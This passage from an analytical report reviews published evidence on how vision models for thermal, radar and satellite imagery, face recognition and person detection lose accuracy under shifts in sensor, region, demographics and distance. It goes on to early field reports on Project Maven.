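| UPerNet | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

UPerNet's score fell by 0.25 when the camera changed, and training it on thermal images recovered 0.13. So about half of the loss came from the mismatch between training and use. For the other networks, this share ranges from 40% to two thirds. The rest of the loss may be because thermal images contain less texture, but it may also come from the labels, which Jiang and colleagues transferred from the colour images although the two cameras' views don't match exactly. The robot filmed mostly vegetation, at one site in May, so the test is a better guide to terrain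 than to vehicles.

Thermal images are sometimes easier for a detector than colour ones. On paired road images of people, bicycles and cars, *Residual Optimal Transport-Based Experts Collaboration Towards Modality-Aware Infrared-Visible Object Detection* (2026) reports that the detector Faster R-CNN scored 64.9 on colour images and 74.4 on infrared ones, after training on each type. A warm person stands out against a cool street, so a detector trained on infrared images can find them easily.

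Some detectors work on thermal images even without thermal training, but their results vary widely between datasets. *Thermal-Det* (2026) tested six detectors that take class names as text and had learned from colour images. Grounding DINO's AP at 0.5 overlap was 72.9 on one thermal dataset, 63.6 on another, and 14.4 and 9.3 on two more. On the dataset where it scored 14.4, even an adapted version almost never found motorcycles or traffic lights, but it did fairly well on people and cars. A low average can therefore hide useful performance on the classes an army cares about most, while a dataset with only a few easy classes may produce a high average.

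Models that outline objects seem to transfer to infrared images better than models that identify them in words. *Segment Anything*, a general model that outlines objects without naming them, traces hot objects in infrared images well because their edges are sharp, according to *SGDFuse* (2025), though the evidence is mainly a set of example pictures. CLIP, which matches images with text, does much worse. In *TMT* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026), it ranked the right caption first for only 5.0% of 1,000 infrared images. Adapting it with about 70,000 pairs of infrared and colour images raised this to 6.7%, while fine-tuning on captioned infrared images raised it to 18.1%.

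The evidence on large vision-language models conflicts. *RGB-Th-Bench* (Moshtaghi, Khajavi and Pajarinen, 2025) tested 19 of them on pairs of colour and thermal images, and even the strongest had difficulty with the thermal ones. In *Thermo-VL* (2026), however, Qwen2.5-VL correctly answered 86.3% of questions about thermal images, 83.0% about colour images and 76.3% about both together. The questions probably matter as much as the sensor, because "Is there a person?" is easier to answer from a thermal image than "Which of these engines ran most recently?"

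### Radar

Radar is a harder test of transfer. *Cross-modal learning for SAR target recognition using optical vision foundation models* (Hirsch, Hopgood and colleagues, 2026) tested DINOv3, a Meta foundation model trained on 1.7 billion optical images, on radar images of ten types of civilian vehicle in Dayton, Ohio. With a linear probe trained on radar, the model identified 26.9% of the vehicles, where guessing would give 10%. Fine-tuning it on about 456,000 radar images raised this to only 29.8%.

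They then averaged DINOv3's features for optical images of each vehicle type and trained the radar model to produce features close to that average. This raised accuracy to 33.3%, so the optical images contained some useful information. But the test set has only 770 images, and the model classified about 27 more of them correctly than it did with ordinary fine-tuning.

Besides speckle, a severe prevalence shift contributes to these low scores, since sedans make up 80% of the training images and 10% of the test images. Hirsch and colleagues also merged sedans, SUVs, pickups and vans into one class, which raised the linear probe's accuracy to 41.1% and the best model's to 52.2%. The merged class makes up 40% of the test set, so a model that always predicted it would have scored 40%.

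Transfer from radar to optical images is also poor. According to *SARVLM* (2025), a model trained only on radar correctly classified 7% to 11% of optical scenes.

### Long range and weak links

Much of the public research on infrared images of military vehicles uses one US collection, DSIAC, on which GPT-4o's accuracy dropped beyond two kilometres. *Improving Object Detection by Modifying Synthetic Data with Explainable AI* (2024) describes the collection as dating from 2006 and showing nine vehicles driving in rough circles. That project used only images from one to two kilometres, partly because more distant vehicles had too little resolution. *YOLOatr* (2025) separates studies that test at the same distances as in training from those that test at longer ones. Only the longer-distance tests measure a shift in range, and they use the same few vehicles.

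Turbulence is easier to isolate in simulation. *JDATT* (2025) turned each of about 5,000 COCO photographs into a 50-frame video with simulated distortion, so only the turbulence varied. Restoration software made the frames measurably closer to the originals. But this doesn't guarantee better detection, because software that smooths out ripples could also erase a target a few pixels wide.

Compression affects some objects much more than others. In a test of remotely driven cars, *Teleoperating Autonomous Vehicles over Commercial 5G Networks* (2025) found that bicycles became nearly undetectable in low-quality video compressed with H.265, a common standard. One answer is to use more of the data for small objects. The method in *Spend the Bits Where the Tiny Objects Are* (2026) matched another method's accuracy on tiny objects with 42.4% less data, but needed more data than that method for good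 accuracy across all object sizes.

In *Semantics First, Pixels Later*, Xu (2026) measured how much compression a COCO-trained detector can tolerate. The detector and a tracker processed drone video of people, and a language model used the results to answer questions, mostly about whether, where and when several people had converged. When the detector ran on the drone, 74.3% of the answers were correct, compared with 57.4% for a language model that received no information about the video. When the same detector ran on the ground, the answers were just as accurate if the video link carried about 100 kilobits per second, but less accurate at 64 or below.

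A drone that runs the detector on board can send short records of events instead of video. These records needed only 0.13 kilobits per second, and accuracy barely fell even on a very slow simulated link, but almost all the videos in this part of the test show one sports ground. On videos from other places, the drone's records did not help. Records made from human annotations of those videos did, so the problem lay in the detector and tracker rather than the link. On a small computer suited to a drone, the system processed 4.5 frames per second, and when it ran at a rate the computer could sustain, the share of events it found fell from 69% to 28%.

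### Translating colour into infrared

Labelled colour drone footage is much more common than labelled infrared footage, so an obvious remedy is to convert colour images into infrared ones. In *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) at the Dutch research organisation TNO tested this using five datasets of paired colour and infrared drone images.

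Three of the datasets (DroneVehicle, Caltech and M3OT) were used to train both the translators and a baseline vehicle detector, RF-DETR. The other two were for testing. Kust4K resembles the training sets, while VTUAV's drones flew at 5 to 20 metres, far lower than most of the others. The baseline was trained only on infrared images, so its training data matched these two test sets in sensor type but not in location. On the stricter AP@0.5:0.95, it scored 63.3 on test images from the three training datasets, 50.8 on Kust4K and 25.6 on VTUAV.

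Eker and colleagues then added colour images from the two new datasets to the training set, unchanged, converted to greyscale or translated into infrared. The best translator combined the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 with ControlNet, an add-on that makes the generated image follow the layout of the original.

| Images added to training | Kust4K | VTUAV |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8 | 25.6 |
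| Colour | 57.1 | 30.1 |
| Greyscale | 59.3 | 33.7 |
| Translated | 60.0 | 37.3 |
| Translated, in three infrared styles | 59.3 | 40.6 |
| Greyscale and translated | 62.4 | 40.2 |
| Greyscale and translated, in three styles | 61.2 | 41.6 |
| Real infrared | 67.5 | 52.3 |

Training on greyscale images, which contain no information about heat, gave about half of the gain from training on real infrared images on Kust4K and 30% of it on VTUAV. Unfamiliar heights, angles and backgrounds, rather than infrared itself, therefore caused much of the baseline's problem. Translation added little on Kust4K but more on VTUAV, where the shift was larger. The best mixtures still scored 5 points below real infrared on Kust4K and 11 points below it on VTUAV.

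Translation can also make results worse. One lightly fine-tuned editing model, FLUX.2, sometimes moved the vehicles, so the original boxes no longer fitted them. Adding its images lowered the score by 4.5 points on both datasets.

The gap remains because a colour image doesn't show which engines are warm. A model that translates colour images into infrared can only predict heat from the infrared images it was trained on, and these show civilian traffic, so it can't learn where a T-72 gets hot. Eker and colleagues also discarded image pairs they could not align, most often because the colour image was too dark. The test therefore probably under-represents night, when armies need thermal cameras most.

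### New regions from the same kind of satellite image

The best evidence on how a change of location affects detectors comes from Al-Emadi, Yang and Ofli (2025), in *Benchmarking Object Detectors under Real-World Distribution Shifts in Satellite Imagery*. They trained six detectors on satellite images from one climate zone or disaster and tested them on others. The detectors had to find 16 object classes in the climate test, and damaged and undamaged buildings in the disaster tests. The table gives Grounding DINO's results, again as AP@0.5:0.95.

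| Test images | Trained on the same region or event | Trained on one other | Trained on several others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tropical zone | 12.9 | 7.5 | 8.8 |
| Arid zone | 10.8 | 10.0 | 11.0 |
| Temperate zone | 13.1 | 7.1 | 9.3 |
| Floods in India | 6.7 | 3.3 | – |
| Floods in the US | 31.3 | 10.8 | – |
| Hurricane Florence | 39.3 | 17.4 | 28.2 |
| Hurricane Michael | 24.2 | 9.3 | 12.8 |
| Hurricane Harvey | 31.0 | 7.7 | 9.4 |
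| Hurricane Matthew | 3.3 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

On US images, a detector trained on floods in India was about a third as accurate as one trained on floods in the US. With Faster R-CNN, an older design not trained on text, the India-trained version scored 1.8 and the US-trained version 25.5, so only 7% of the accuracy remained. This supports the argument that broad pretraining reduces covariate shift, though a loss of two thirds is still severe. Even hurricanes in the same part of the world differed enough to cut the score by more than half.

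The arid zone is only an apparent exception, because detectors trained in the other two zones had nearly three times as much data, which roughly offset the disadvantage of training in a different region. The arid training set has about 43,000 labelled objects, while the other two have more than 117,000 each. Training on several regions may likewise help partly because it provides more images.

These benchmarks can show that a detector fails to transfer even when the images are clear and nobody is hiding, which is a good reason to reject claims that high accuracy in one region carries over to another. They can't be used to estimate an error rate in war. Project Maven's models also lost accuracy between theatres, but a score on Hurricane Harvey images doesn't predict how much. The satellite images contain no decoys or howitzers under camouflage nets, and a flooded house looks different from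 a shelled one. A war zone could even be easier in some respects, for example if it is a desert with little traffic. *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (2026) adds that common aerial benchmarks draw heavily on certain places and periods, and that several conditions change together, so it is rarely possible to tell what caused a drop in score.

### What the remedies cost

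Labelled images from the place of use gave the largest gain in the infrared tests. Adding no more than about 3,300 real infrared images from the two new datasets doubled the VTUAV score of Eker and colleagues' detector, although it had already trained on many more from elsewhere. The added images were fairly similar to the test images, so the gain would probably be smaller in another season or with another camera.

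Fine-tuning on a new sensor can also cause catastrophic forgetting. Medeiros, Belal and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Modality Prompt for Adapting Vision-Language Object Detectors*, fully fine-tuned YOLO-World on thermal images of pedestrians. Its AP at 0.5 overlap rose from 81.0 to 97.4 on such images but fell from 51.9 to 0.1 on COCO. They then left the detector unchanged and trained a small network to alter each thermal image before detection. This method scored 95.6 on the pedestrian images and did not lower the COCO score, because an operator can switch the extra network off. On thermal road images it scored only 69.0, against 80.5 for full fine-tuning. Eker and colleagues used a simpler way to avoid forgetting, which was to keep the old images in the training set.

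Synthetic thermal images require no thermal labels, but the gains are smaller. *Thermal-Det* combined them with unlabelled pairs of colour and thermal images and scored three to four points higher than Grounding DINO on the four datasets described above. If an army has only colour footage of a region where it will soon fly thermal cameras, translation looks like the better stopgap, provided someone labels the footage and checks that the vehicles haven't moved.

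Using several sensors at once requires more equipment and doesn't always help. Faster R-CNN scored 73.1 with colour and infrared together and 74.4 with infrared alone. In Jiang and colleagues' test, training on both kinds of image lowered UPerNet's score on colour images by only 0.03, but DeepLabV3+'s score fell from 0.75 to 0.60. *Modality Dominance-Aware Optimization for Embodied RGB-Infrared Perception* (2026) found that a jointly trained detector can rely too heavily on colour and perform much worse when it receives only infrared. A drone with such a detector could pass its daytime trials and lose much of its accuracy at night, when the colour camera shows almost nothing.

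## Tests of face recognition and person detection across groups and conditions

Government laboratories have tested face recognition on millions of real photographs, far more than anyone has used to test vehicle detectors on military images. The best systems are very accurate on good portraits. But a system's false match rate can be a hundred times higher for one group of people than for another, and most of the test photographs look very different from a face seen from a drone.

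### From a face to an alert

A face recognition system finds the face, rotates and scales it to a standard position, and then computes the feature vector. Failures in the early steps are easy to overlook, but a test that leaves out the images where they occur would make the system look better than it is. Geradts (2026), in *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison*, tested a commercial system that found no face in 22% of the images at its default setting, most of which showed small faces in simulated surveillance footage. Allowing smaller faces cut the failures to 3.3%.

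A passport gate makes a one-to-one check, while a watch list requires a one-to-many search. In a search, the operator can ask for every candidate above a similarity threshold, or for a fixed number of the most similar faces, whatever their scores. Without a threshold, a search for someone who isn't in the gallery always returns a list of the wrong people.

If f is the false match rate for a single comparison and N is the number of people in the gallery, the chance that someone who isn't in it triggers at least one false alert is

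1 − (1 − f)ᴺ,

because the system stays silent only if all N comparisons fall below the threshold. Take a watch list of 10,000 people and a false match rate of one in a million. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) describes modern systems as capable of an even lower rate on government-type photographs while missing fewer than 1% of true matches. About 1% of people who aren't on the list then trigger an alert, or about 1,000 of 100,000 passers-by. If the false match rate is ten times higher for some group, about 9.5% of its members trigger one, or about 9,500 of 100,000.

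Suppose ten of the 100,000 passers-by are on the list and the system recognises nine of them. Fewer than one alert in 100 would then be correct at the lower false match rate, and fewer than one in 1,000 at the higher one.

The formula assumes that the comparisons are independent, but often they aren't. A blurred face may resemble many people at once, so the false matches are concentrated in fewer searches. Some algorithms also adjust each score according to the rest of the gallery, which can keep the number of false alerts roughly constant as the gallery grows. For those algorithms, the false alert rate can be reliably measured only by testing searches directly.

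The calculation also uses the same false match rate for everyone in the gallery, although false matches occur mostly between people of the same sex and region. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026) gives an example with 20,000 women and 80,000 men in the gallery. The false match rate is one in 100,000 between women, one in ten million between men, and zero between a woman and a man. A woman who isn't in the gallery has about an 18% chance of triggering a false alert, compared with 0.8% for a man who isn't in it.

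A military watch list may come close to the worst case for false matches. If the people on the list and the people passing a checkpoint are all young men from the same region, almost every comparison is between people who are easy to confuse.

### False matches by sex, age and region of birth

The most detailed figures come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) describes a test in which algorithms search a gallery of about 728,000 border-crossing photographs for matches to about 858,000 visa-style photographs. All the photographs show adults born in Eastern Europe, West Africa, South Asia or East Asia. For each algorithm, NIST sets the threshold so that 0.2% of Eastern European women who aren't in the gallery trigger a false alert, then applies that threshold to everyone.

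In one of NIST's examples, East Asian women trigger false alerts about 200 times as often as Eastern European women. In another, West African women trigger them about 19 times as often. NIST also highlights an algorithm for which no group's rate is more than three times that of Eastern European women, so large gaps are not inevitable.

The ratios of 200 and 19 partly reflect the make-up of the gallery. The gallery contains about 94,000 East Asian women, 28,000 Eastern European women and 11,000 West African women, so an East Asian woman has many more chances to match someone falsely. After adjusting for these numbers, the ratio of 200 falls to roughly 60 per comparison, and the ratio of 19 rises to roughly 50. The two gaps are therefore similar in size, although the alert rates make one look ten times larger than the other.

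Grother also gives one-to-one results by country for an algorithm the company Innovatrics submitted in 2023. The table shows how often the algorithm falsely matches two men aged 20 to 35 born in the same country.

| Country of birth | False match rate | Compared with Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1 in 40,000 | 1 |
| Ukraine | 1 in 26,000 | 1.5 |
| Iran | 1 in 11,000 | 3.7 |
| Iraq | 1 in 6,000 | 6.6 |
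| Vietnam | 1 in 1,600 | 25 |
| Ghana | 1 in 1,550 | 26 |

An army that chose this threshold using photographs of Russian men would get six to seven times as many false matches per comparison among Iraqi men as among Russian men. The problem in Ukraine is that the algorithm falsely matches a Russian with a Ukrainian about as often as it falsely matches two different Russians, so restricting a watch list to Russians does not protect Ukrainian civilians from false matches.

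The range widens when women and other age groups are included. The same algorithm's false match rate is about 1 in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35, 1 in 200 for Kenyan women aged 20 or younger, and 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65. False matches across sexes and ages are much less common, so an old woman would rarely falsely match a list of young men, but she could easily falsely match someone in a gallery that covers a whole population, such as one built from social media.

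Better cameras would not remove these gaps. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that false matches arise mainly because faces are anatomically similar, and that they occur even in pristine photographs. An algorithm that saw few faces from a group during training may give different members of that group similar vectors. Some Chinese algorithms have low false match rates on Chinese faces, which supports this explanation.

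### Who the systems miss

Missed matches depend much more on the photograph than false matches do. A camera can underexpose dark skin or overexpose fair skin, and a camera at a fixed height photographs very tall or short people at an angle. NIST finds that groups differ much less in missed matches than in false matches, at least with the fairly good photographs it uses.

Age at enrolment makes a large difference to how often face search misses people. Grother reports results for a 2024 algorithm from Clearview AI, a company that sells face search, on a gallery of 1.6 million border photographs. When the gallery photograph showed someone in their early teens and the search photograph was taken ten years later, the algorithm missed 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men. It did best on people who were 30 to 60 when enrolled. Many soldiers are in their early twenties, and a gallery may hold only an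 old school photograph of them.

### When a threshold meets a new population

A small change in threshold can make a demographic gap appear or disappear. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test of the Cognitec software that British police used to search the Police National Database. The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers and searched for them among about 180,000 images, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white people and of women and men.

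| Group | False alerts, threshold 0.8 | False alerts, threshold 0.9 | Missed, threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 0% | 9% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 0% | 2% |
| Black | 5.5% | 0% | 13% |

At the lower threshold, 9.9% of searches for Black women who weren't in the gallery returned a wrong person, compared with 0.4% for Black men. At the higher threshold, the system produced no false alerts in 3,914 searches but missed about 8% of the people who were in the gallery. The actual rate of false alerts at that threshold could still be about 1 in 1,300, or somewhat higher because the searches involved only 401 people.

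Operators may also prefer the looser setting. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police forces successfully lobbied to use a system with known bias after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. Soldiers searching for an enemy could well make the same complaint.

Some newer results look better. According to Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm*, the same laboratory tested software from Corsight, an Israeli company whose technology Israel has reportedly used in Gaza. With watch lists of 1,800 and 18,000 images, the laboratory found no statistically significant differences between groups at thresholds of 55 and 63. The published summary does not report the same result for a threshold of 50, which the laboratory also examined.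 Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities* quotes the British government as saying that a new algorithm it has bought for the police also has no statistically significant bias.

These findings don't show that the rates are equal. If the actual false alert rates for two groups were 0.1% and 0.3%, a laboratory running 1,300 searches for each would expect about one false alert in the first group and four in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But a threefold gap would matter a great deal to an army scanning 100,000 people.

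Fairness tests can also mislead when they give each group its own threshold. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) points out that this makes results too optimistic, and follows an international standard that recommends one threshold for everyone. A deployed system usually cannot change its threshold to suit each face. NIST advises operators to base the threshold on the group with the most false alerts, although this causes more missed matches.

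### Small and blurred faces

NIST's demographic tests use good portraits, so Geradts tested face recognition on worse images. Geradts placed 4,991 computer-generated people from 18 ancestry groups in everyday scenes, then degraded the images to simulate surveillance stills (with faces about 64 or 32 pixels wide) and video. In these conditions, false matches were two to three times as common as average among people of South Asian, Southeast Asian or Afro-Caribbean ancestry, and almost absent among Europeans.

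At an overall false match rate of 1 in 1,000, the commercial system missed 17.1% of true matches on the stills and 44.0% on video. That false match rate is a thousand times the one in the watch-list example. With that setting, checking people against a list of 10,000 would produce a false alert for nearly everyone checked.

Geradts found almost no differences between groups on the generated passport photographs, which seems to contradict NIST's findings. The selection process probably explains this. Geradts removed generated people whose passport photographs were too similar to someone else's, including 70% of the West African candidates from one image generator and 26% of the Northern European ones. This removed the pairs most likely to produce false matches, so NIST's real portraits are better evidence of how groups differ on good photographs.

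Tests on real faces support the findings on degraded images, but not the exact ranking of groups. On one set of 800 people, Indian faces had the highest false match rate, at 1.7 times the average, and the rate for Black faces was below average. On another set of 4,000 people, African faces had the highest rate, at 1.6 times the average. White faces had less than a fifth of the average rate on both sets.

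Newer recognisers were more accurate but not fairer. The newest one tested did best on the surveillance stills. On video, however, it missed 44.5% of true matches and had the widest gap between groups in how well its scores reflected the strength of the evidence. Forensic laboratories express that strength as a likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1,000 means the score is 1,000 times as probable if the images show the same person as if they show different people. When Geradts converted scores to ratios the same way for all groups, the ratios overstated the evidence for Indonesian faces relative to Northern European ones by a factor of more than five.

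One partial remedy doesn't require knowing anyone's ancestry. The system compares the new face with a separate collection of 600 faces and takes the 100 highest scores. If their mean is μ and their standard deviation is σ, it replaces each score s from the gallery search with

(s − μ) / σ.

Suppose two people each score 0.50 against a photograph on the watch list, and σ is 0.05 for both. If the first person's mean score against the separate collection is 0.40, the adjusted score is (0.50 − 0.40)/0.05 = 2. If the second resembles many people and has a mean of 0.48, the adjusted score is 0.4. On the simulated video, this method cut the ratio of the highest group's false match rate to the lowest group's from 33 to 12, and cut missed matches from 53% to 30%. A simpler version that uses all 600 scores roughly halved the ratio on the set of 4,000 real people, but a gap between groups remained with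 both methods.

### Video, distance and turbulence

Face recognition in video has improved a great deal. Hom, Grother and Ngan (2025), in *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)*, compared the best algorithms of 2015 and 2024 on the same footage.

| Footage | Gallery size | Missed, best of 2015 | Missed, best of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft boarding gate | 48,000 | 9% | 0% |
| Luggage area | 4,800 | 45% | 0% |
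| Sports arena | 480 | 24% | 3% |
| Airport concourse | 48,000 | 35% | 5% |
| Public space | 4,800 | 26% | 1% |
| Video journalism | 935 | 62% | 20% |

The rows have different limits on false alerts, so they are more useful for showing progress over time than for showing which setting is hardest. Hom and colleagues say the journalism footage is difficult because people often face away from the camera and the gallery photographs are also uncontrolled. Searching a gallery of social media pictures for a face from war footage would have both problems.

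Another test used cooperative people filmed through a long lens, with a gallery of 48,000 and a false alert rate of 1%. Recognition was possible at 300 metres even in strong turbulence, but accuracy fell significantly at 650 metres and beyond. Results varied a lot between algorithms. Enemy soldiers would not cooperate with the camera, so the usable distances in war are probably shorter.

Much of the long-range footage comes from BRIAR, a US intelligence research programme on recognising people from far away and from above. *Person Recognition at Altitude and Range* (Liu, Chimitt and colleagues, 2025) describes videos taken from up to 1,000 metres away and from drones up to 400 metres high, with 15 to 100 pixels between a person's eyes. Capturing that much detail at long range takes special lenses. The thermal camera in the earlier example, with 640 pixels across a 10-degree view, would put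 less than one pixel between the eyes at 300 metres, though it could detect a tank at several times that distance.

Liu and colleagues' system recognizes people by face, body shape and gait together. At a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, it correctly verified identities 34.1 percentage points more often than their earlier version. The gain is large, but it doesn't show that the method would work on soldiers. Clothing affects both gait and body shape, and soldiers wear similar uniforms and carry heavy packs. Software that sharpens a blurred face can also invent features that make it look like someone else's.

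*Expanding on the BRIAR Dataset*, which describes a larger collection from the same programme, concludes that recognition is still much worse at extreme distances and from elevated cameras. Human reviewers may not be able to compensate, since *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025) describes identifying people in aerial footage as very challenging even for humans.

Distance can cause false matches as well as missed ones. Grother shows that a face image of 32 by 24 pixels can get a high similarity score against a photograph of someone else, and that both kinds of error increase as the head turns away. A threshold chosen on clear portraits can therefore produce more false alerts on distant faces.

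### Covered faces, paint and thermal images

Modern face recognition systems can tolerate some covering of the face. Grother placed a 2004 portrait of himself in a gallery of 12 million other people and searched for it with later photographs. Algorithms from around 2023 ranked the portrait first when he wore sunglasses, stood in shadow or had his head turned 60 degrees. By 2026, algorithms could also rank it first from a full profile view, but for at least one photograph the portrait still wasn't among the top 50 candidates. The test involved only one man, and he wasn't trying to hide.

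Covering the face can also increase false matches, because it leaves less of the face to compare. Apple warns that the chance of a false match on its phones is higher for siblings who look alike and for children under 13, and that it rises further when people use the system with a mask. A balaclava hides at least as much as a mask, and a helmet and goggles may hide most of what remains.

Grother distinguishes evasion, in which people try not to match their own photograph, from impersonation, in which they try to match someone else's. Camouflage paint changes the light and dark areas that help define a face, so it would probably cause more misses. It could also cause false matches if the system gives many painted faces similar vectors. Measuring either effect would require images of painted faces, because NIST's portraits contain no comparable change.

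When the search image is thermal, a face recognition system usually has to match it against a gallery of ordinary photographs. A thermal camera can detect a warm person at night without recording the details that distinguish that person from someone else. Results from visa photographs can't be used to estimate the error rate for thermal searches, even if the person and the distance are the same.

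### Injury and death

Grother lists four causes of remaining errors: very poor image quality, ageing over many years, childhood, and injury. He doesn't give a separate error rate for injury. A single figure for "injured faces" would not be very informative, because swelling, burns, bandages and missing tissue alter a face in different ways.

Most of the available measurements on the dead are of irises, the coloured rings around the pupils. Trokielewicz, Czajka and Maciejewicz (2018), in *Post-mortem Human Iris Recognition*, photographed irises in a mortuary and tested four recognition methods. More than 90% of the irises were still recognisable a few hours after death. About 22 hours later, as the corneas became cloudy, the recognition rate fell to between 13.3% and 73.3%, depending on the method.

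*Post-mortem Iris Decomposition and its Dynamics in Morgue Conditions* (2019) describes an earlier test on 43 people that missed about 30% of true matches and made no false ones. It also cites evidence that irises can occasionally be recognised 21 days after death, and that false matches are significantly more likely when a system compares images of the living with images of the dead. The false matches are more worrying for anyone searching for a dead soldier in a gallery of living people, because a threshold that works for the living would produce too many wrong names for the dead if faces behave the same way.

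These numbers can't be applied directly to faces. A cloudy cornea can ruin an iris image while the face is still recognisable, and a facial wound can leave the iris intact. Conditions are also much more stable in a mortuary than in a field. Bolme and colleagues, whose work the 2019 paper cites, tracked faces, fingerprints and irises on bodies decomposing outdoors, where conditions are closer to those in war. But weather, insects, water and injury vary so much that a few bodies in one place could not provide a general error rate.

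The choice of search method is especially important for identifying the dead. Ukraine has used Clearview AI to identify dead soldiers, many of whom may have no photograph in the gallery. If the operator asks for the eight most similar faces with no threshold, every search for someone without a photograph there returns eight wrong people, and a family could be wrongly told that a relative has died.

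Human review is a limited safeguard. Grother considers algorithms far better than people at comparing unfamiliar faces, especially when the reviewer is tired, untrained, hurried or looking at an unfamiliar population. These conditions are common in war. People may be better than software at recognising someone they know well, so a comrade's or relative's judgement could be more reliable than a stranger's, but they too may struggle to recognise a badly damaged face.

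### Detecting people

Person detection doesn't match people against a gallery or name them, but its error rates can still differ between groups. The STORE scores described earlier combine all people into one class, so they can't show whether the detectors miss children more often than adults, or people lying down more often than people standing. A detector could keep the same average precision while getting better at detecting soldiers and worse at detecting civilians.

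The closest comparison to battlefield person detection is research on pedestrian detectors for driverless cars. Older tests found that these detectors missed children more often than adults, while differences by skin tone were less consistent. Children are smaller, so they take up fewer pixels in an image. Because the tests used upright people on streets, their error rates cannot be applied to an armed drone.

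An overhead view changes which people are hardest to detect. If a drone camera points straight down from 100 metres, with a 60-degree field of view and an image 1,920 pixels wide, a standing adult's shoulders span about 8 pixels, while an adult lying flat is about 29 pixels long and covers more of the image. But the detector's training data may include few people lying down, and the extra pixels don't help much if it misclassifies the shape as debris. A wheelchair, crutches or a missing limb can also change a person's outline, as can carrying a child or being carried on a stretcher.

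Combining detectors can reduce false alarms but can also make the system miss more people. Liu and colleagues found that their main detector sometimes classified traffic cones and robotic fixtures as people, so they kept a detection only if YOLOv8 also detected a body there. This reduced false alarms without increasing misses on their data. Misses could be much more common in a different population. If each detector independently missed 10% of people lying down, a system that required both detections would miss 19% of them.

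Whether a miss or a false alarm is worse depends on how the detector is used. If a drone searches for people to attack, a false alarm can put someone in danger, but if an operator is checking that no civilians are near a target, missing a child is more dangerous. A single score for "person" hides which groups are affected and what each error leads to, so a useful test would have to report misses and false alarms separately for each use.

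A test would also need many more people from small groups than the usual drone datasets provide. Reliably detecting a difference between missing 10% of adults and 15% of children takes roughly 700 independent examples of each, and hundreds of frames of the same child don't count as independent examples. The number needed grows quickly if the test also separates people by posture, clothing, camera and time of day.

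Existing tests have large gaps in the populations they cover. NIST's search test includes people born in Ukraine, Russia and Afghanistan, but none born in the Middle East. Its one-to-one results include Iran and Iraq, but they come from good portraits rather than images of faces covered in dust or seen from above. Geradts found that the commercial system's false match rate for Middle Eastern faces was at the median of the seven groups on one set of real photographs. That is mildly reassuring for ordinary images, but it is little evidence of how well the system would work on a wounded person in Gaza filmed by a drone at night.

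## Military trials and reports from wars

Armies rarely publish how often their vision models are right in the field, so outsiders rely on remarks by officers, reporting by a few journalists and claims by the companies that sell the software. These sources can show that a model failed in a particular place, and sometimes why, but seldom how often, because percentages are usually published without the number of images, the list of classes or a definition of "accuracy".

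An officer who calls a model "60% accurate" could be describing very different performance. Suppose a drone films 100 tanks, and the model draws boxes around 60 of them and around 15 tractors. It has found 60% of the tanks, and 80% of its boxes are correct. If it also boxes another 125 tractors, it has still found 60% of the tanks, but only 30% of its boxes are correct. A commander might well use the model in the first case but switch it off in the second.

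The fullest public record concerns Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone video automatically. Most of it comes from one journalist, Katrina Manson of Bloomberg, who conducted hundreds of interviews for her 2026 book *Project Maven*. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of her book, notes that the project has been exempt from freedom of information requests for years and that readers may wonder whether some sources gave Manson a curated view. When several news sites give the same figure for Maven, they are usually repeating Manson's reporting rather than confirming it.

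### Somalia

People use the name "Maven" for two things. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* distinguishes the wider project, which includes the vision models, from Maven Smart System, a digital map that displays the models' detections alongside many other kinds of intelligence. The map can work well even when the models perform badly, so praise for the system is weak evidence of how accurately the models recognise tanks.

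The project began with a demonstration for which, according to Kraus, a Pentagon official paid a startup $120,000. The startup trained a model on unclassified drone video to put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain object appeared. The demonstration impressed the deputy defence secretary, who wanted working models in the field by the end of 2017. The team sent the models to US special operators in Somalia, partly because a failure there wouldn't upset many people.

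The operators soon stopped using the models. Manson explains why in an interview with Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*. The models examined each frame of video separately, so the box around an object vanished whenever they failed to recognise it. At 30 frames a second, a detector that finds a truck in 80% of frames drops the box in six frames every second, on average. A test that averages over frames would give this detector a respectable 80%, but the analyst would see a flickering box. The models also flagged far too many objects.

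Maven then sent someone who understood drone analysis to work alongside the operators and adjust the display. One issue was whether to mark a person with an outline or a solid blob, since a blob could cover a weapon on the person's shoulder. During a live raid, a model detected someone hiding in bushes whom none of the screeners had noticed. But Kraus reports that more than half of Maven's detections at this stage were wrong.

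An analyst can dismiss a false detection in a second or two, so a model that is wrong more than half the time may still be useful if it occasionally finds a person analysts missed. The same error rate would be disastrous in a weapon that attacked whatever the model detected.

Nearly two years after the Pentagon began bringing AI to the battlefield, General Mike Holmes, the head of US Air Combat Command, said that the algorithms were improving but weren't yet as reliable as teams of people. He also saw promise in the technology (Weisgerber, *The US Military's AI Can't Find Targets On Its Own*).

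Poor labels may explain some of the early errors. Manson told The Wire China that the project had access to several years of old drone video but couldn't integrate it with current systems. Volunteers from the armed services labelled images inconsistently, and some wrote expletives on them in frustration. The quality of commercial labelling varied by firm, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over part of Maven, now has a $700 million contract for labelling alone. A model trained on bad labels makes mistakes even on images similar to its training data, so the Somalia figure can't be attributed to distribution shift.

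### From the desert to the Philippines and Ukraine

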